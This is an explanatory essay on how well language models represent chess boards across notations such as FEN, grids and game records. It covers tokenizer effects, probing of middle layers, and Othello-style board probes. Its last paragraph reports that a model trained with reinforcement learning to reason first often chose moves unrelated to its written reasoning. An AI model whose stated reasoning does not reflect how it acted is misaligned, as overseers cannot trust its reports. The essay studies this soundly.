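Adding grids to the training made the model better at FEN. But even after learning both formats, it could not use a grid as an intermediate step between two FEN strings until its training included examples of doing so. The Othello networks similarly needed a few shared tokens before their two vocabularies aligned. The lower rows of the table also involved more training examples (250,000 in the last row, 100,000 in the second), so some of the later gains may come from the additional examples.

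Given these results, a model may still have an internal board even if exercises in reading the new notation don't restore its performance. It may not connect the new skill to that board, and adding some examples of the complete route would help to check this. The tester also needs a control, because the exercises may teach the model chess as well as notation. The same exercises could be given to a model that plays badly in FEN. If it improves as much in the new notation as the stronger model does, the exercises have taught it more than how to read.

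Training can fail because of how the tokenizer splits the notation. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* reports that two language models, Llama and Pythia, failed to learn chess from FEN until the researchers changed the tokenizers to give every piece and every empty square its own token. The Llama model went from finding the best move in about 0.6% of positions to about 58%. Someone who had stopped after the first attempt might have concluded that language models can't learn chess from FEN.

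The same researchers trained two small networks of the same size, one on board positions written in FEN and one on game records, which list each game's moves. The FEN network found the best move just over 60% of the time, and the game-record network found it 40% of the time. In games against weakened versions of Stockfish, the Llama model reached an estimated Elo rating of 2630, and the game-record network reached 2000. The researchers think the game-record network did worse because it had to reconstruct the board before choosing a move, which took up some of its capacity.

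This fits the idea that translation hurts performance. The network trained on game records made legal moves almost every time, so it must have kept track of much of the board, but it still played worse. However, the comparison was not clean, because the two small networks learned from different collections of positions and only the FEN network could look at the whole input at once. The researchers also trained each network only once. The Llama model's prompt listed the legal moves, so its legal-move rate of 99.9% is weak evidence that it knows the rules.

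Before training Qwen2.5 further, Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that it did about equally well with FEN, FEN with spaces between the characters, and grids. But it was so bad at chess that there was little room for a difference to show. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter version on grids, and it did better than gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI model, on several chess tests. These tests also used grids, so they don't show whether the skill carried over to FEN.

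### Finding the stage that fails

Researchers can sometimes look inside a model to see whether it solved a problem but failed to express the answer. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) did this for single words. Bafna, Li and colleagues asked two 8-billion-parameter models, Aya-23 and Llama 3.1, to translate 400 words from each of three languages into 36 others. They ran the activity of the middle layers through the model's final output step to see which word each layer would have produced. If a middle layer gave the right word in a language other than the target, such as "cat" in English, they counted the problem as solved at that point.

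More than 90% of the correct final answers had appeared at an earlier layer in a language other than the target, which suggests that the models often work in two stages. When the final answer was wrong, the models had often found the right meaning but failed to translate it into the target language. These translation failures made up more than half of all failures in 65% of language pairs for Aya and 78% for Llama. These figures may be somewhat high, because a task counted as solved if the right word appeared in any of dozens of languages at any layer before the last.

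A chess player reading an unfamiliar notation has trouble with the input instead. The closest parallel in the study is Telugu, which neither model officially supports. When the words to translate were in Telugu, Aya usually failed before it reached the right meaning in any language. Researchers can therefore use the method to tell whether a model failed to understand the question or failed to write the answer.

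A tester would need probes to read a chess board from a model's activity, because a board is not a single word. Each notation would need a separate probe, as for the two Othello vocabularies. It would be strong evidence for narrow coverage if the probes found a board when the model read FEN, and altering that board changed the moves to match, but no probe found a board when the model read the new notation. If the probes find the right board in both notations and the model still plays badly in the new one, the trouble comes later, when the model uses the board or writes its move. Finding no board in either notation would support the missing-model explanation, but the tester may have looked for the wrong thing, as researchers did when they first looked for black and white discs in Othello-GPT.

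Probing requires access to the network, which outside researchers don't have for most leading models, and a model's written reasoning is a poor substitute. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained one version of their model to name the best move immediately, then used reinforcement learning to make it reason first. Its moves improved, but they were often unrelated to the reasoning it had written. A version trained on sequences of several moves mostly avoided this problem. The board a model writes down may therefore be less accurate than the one it holds internally, or it may be correct but play no part in choosing the move.
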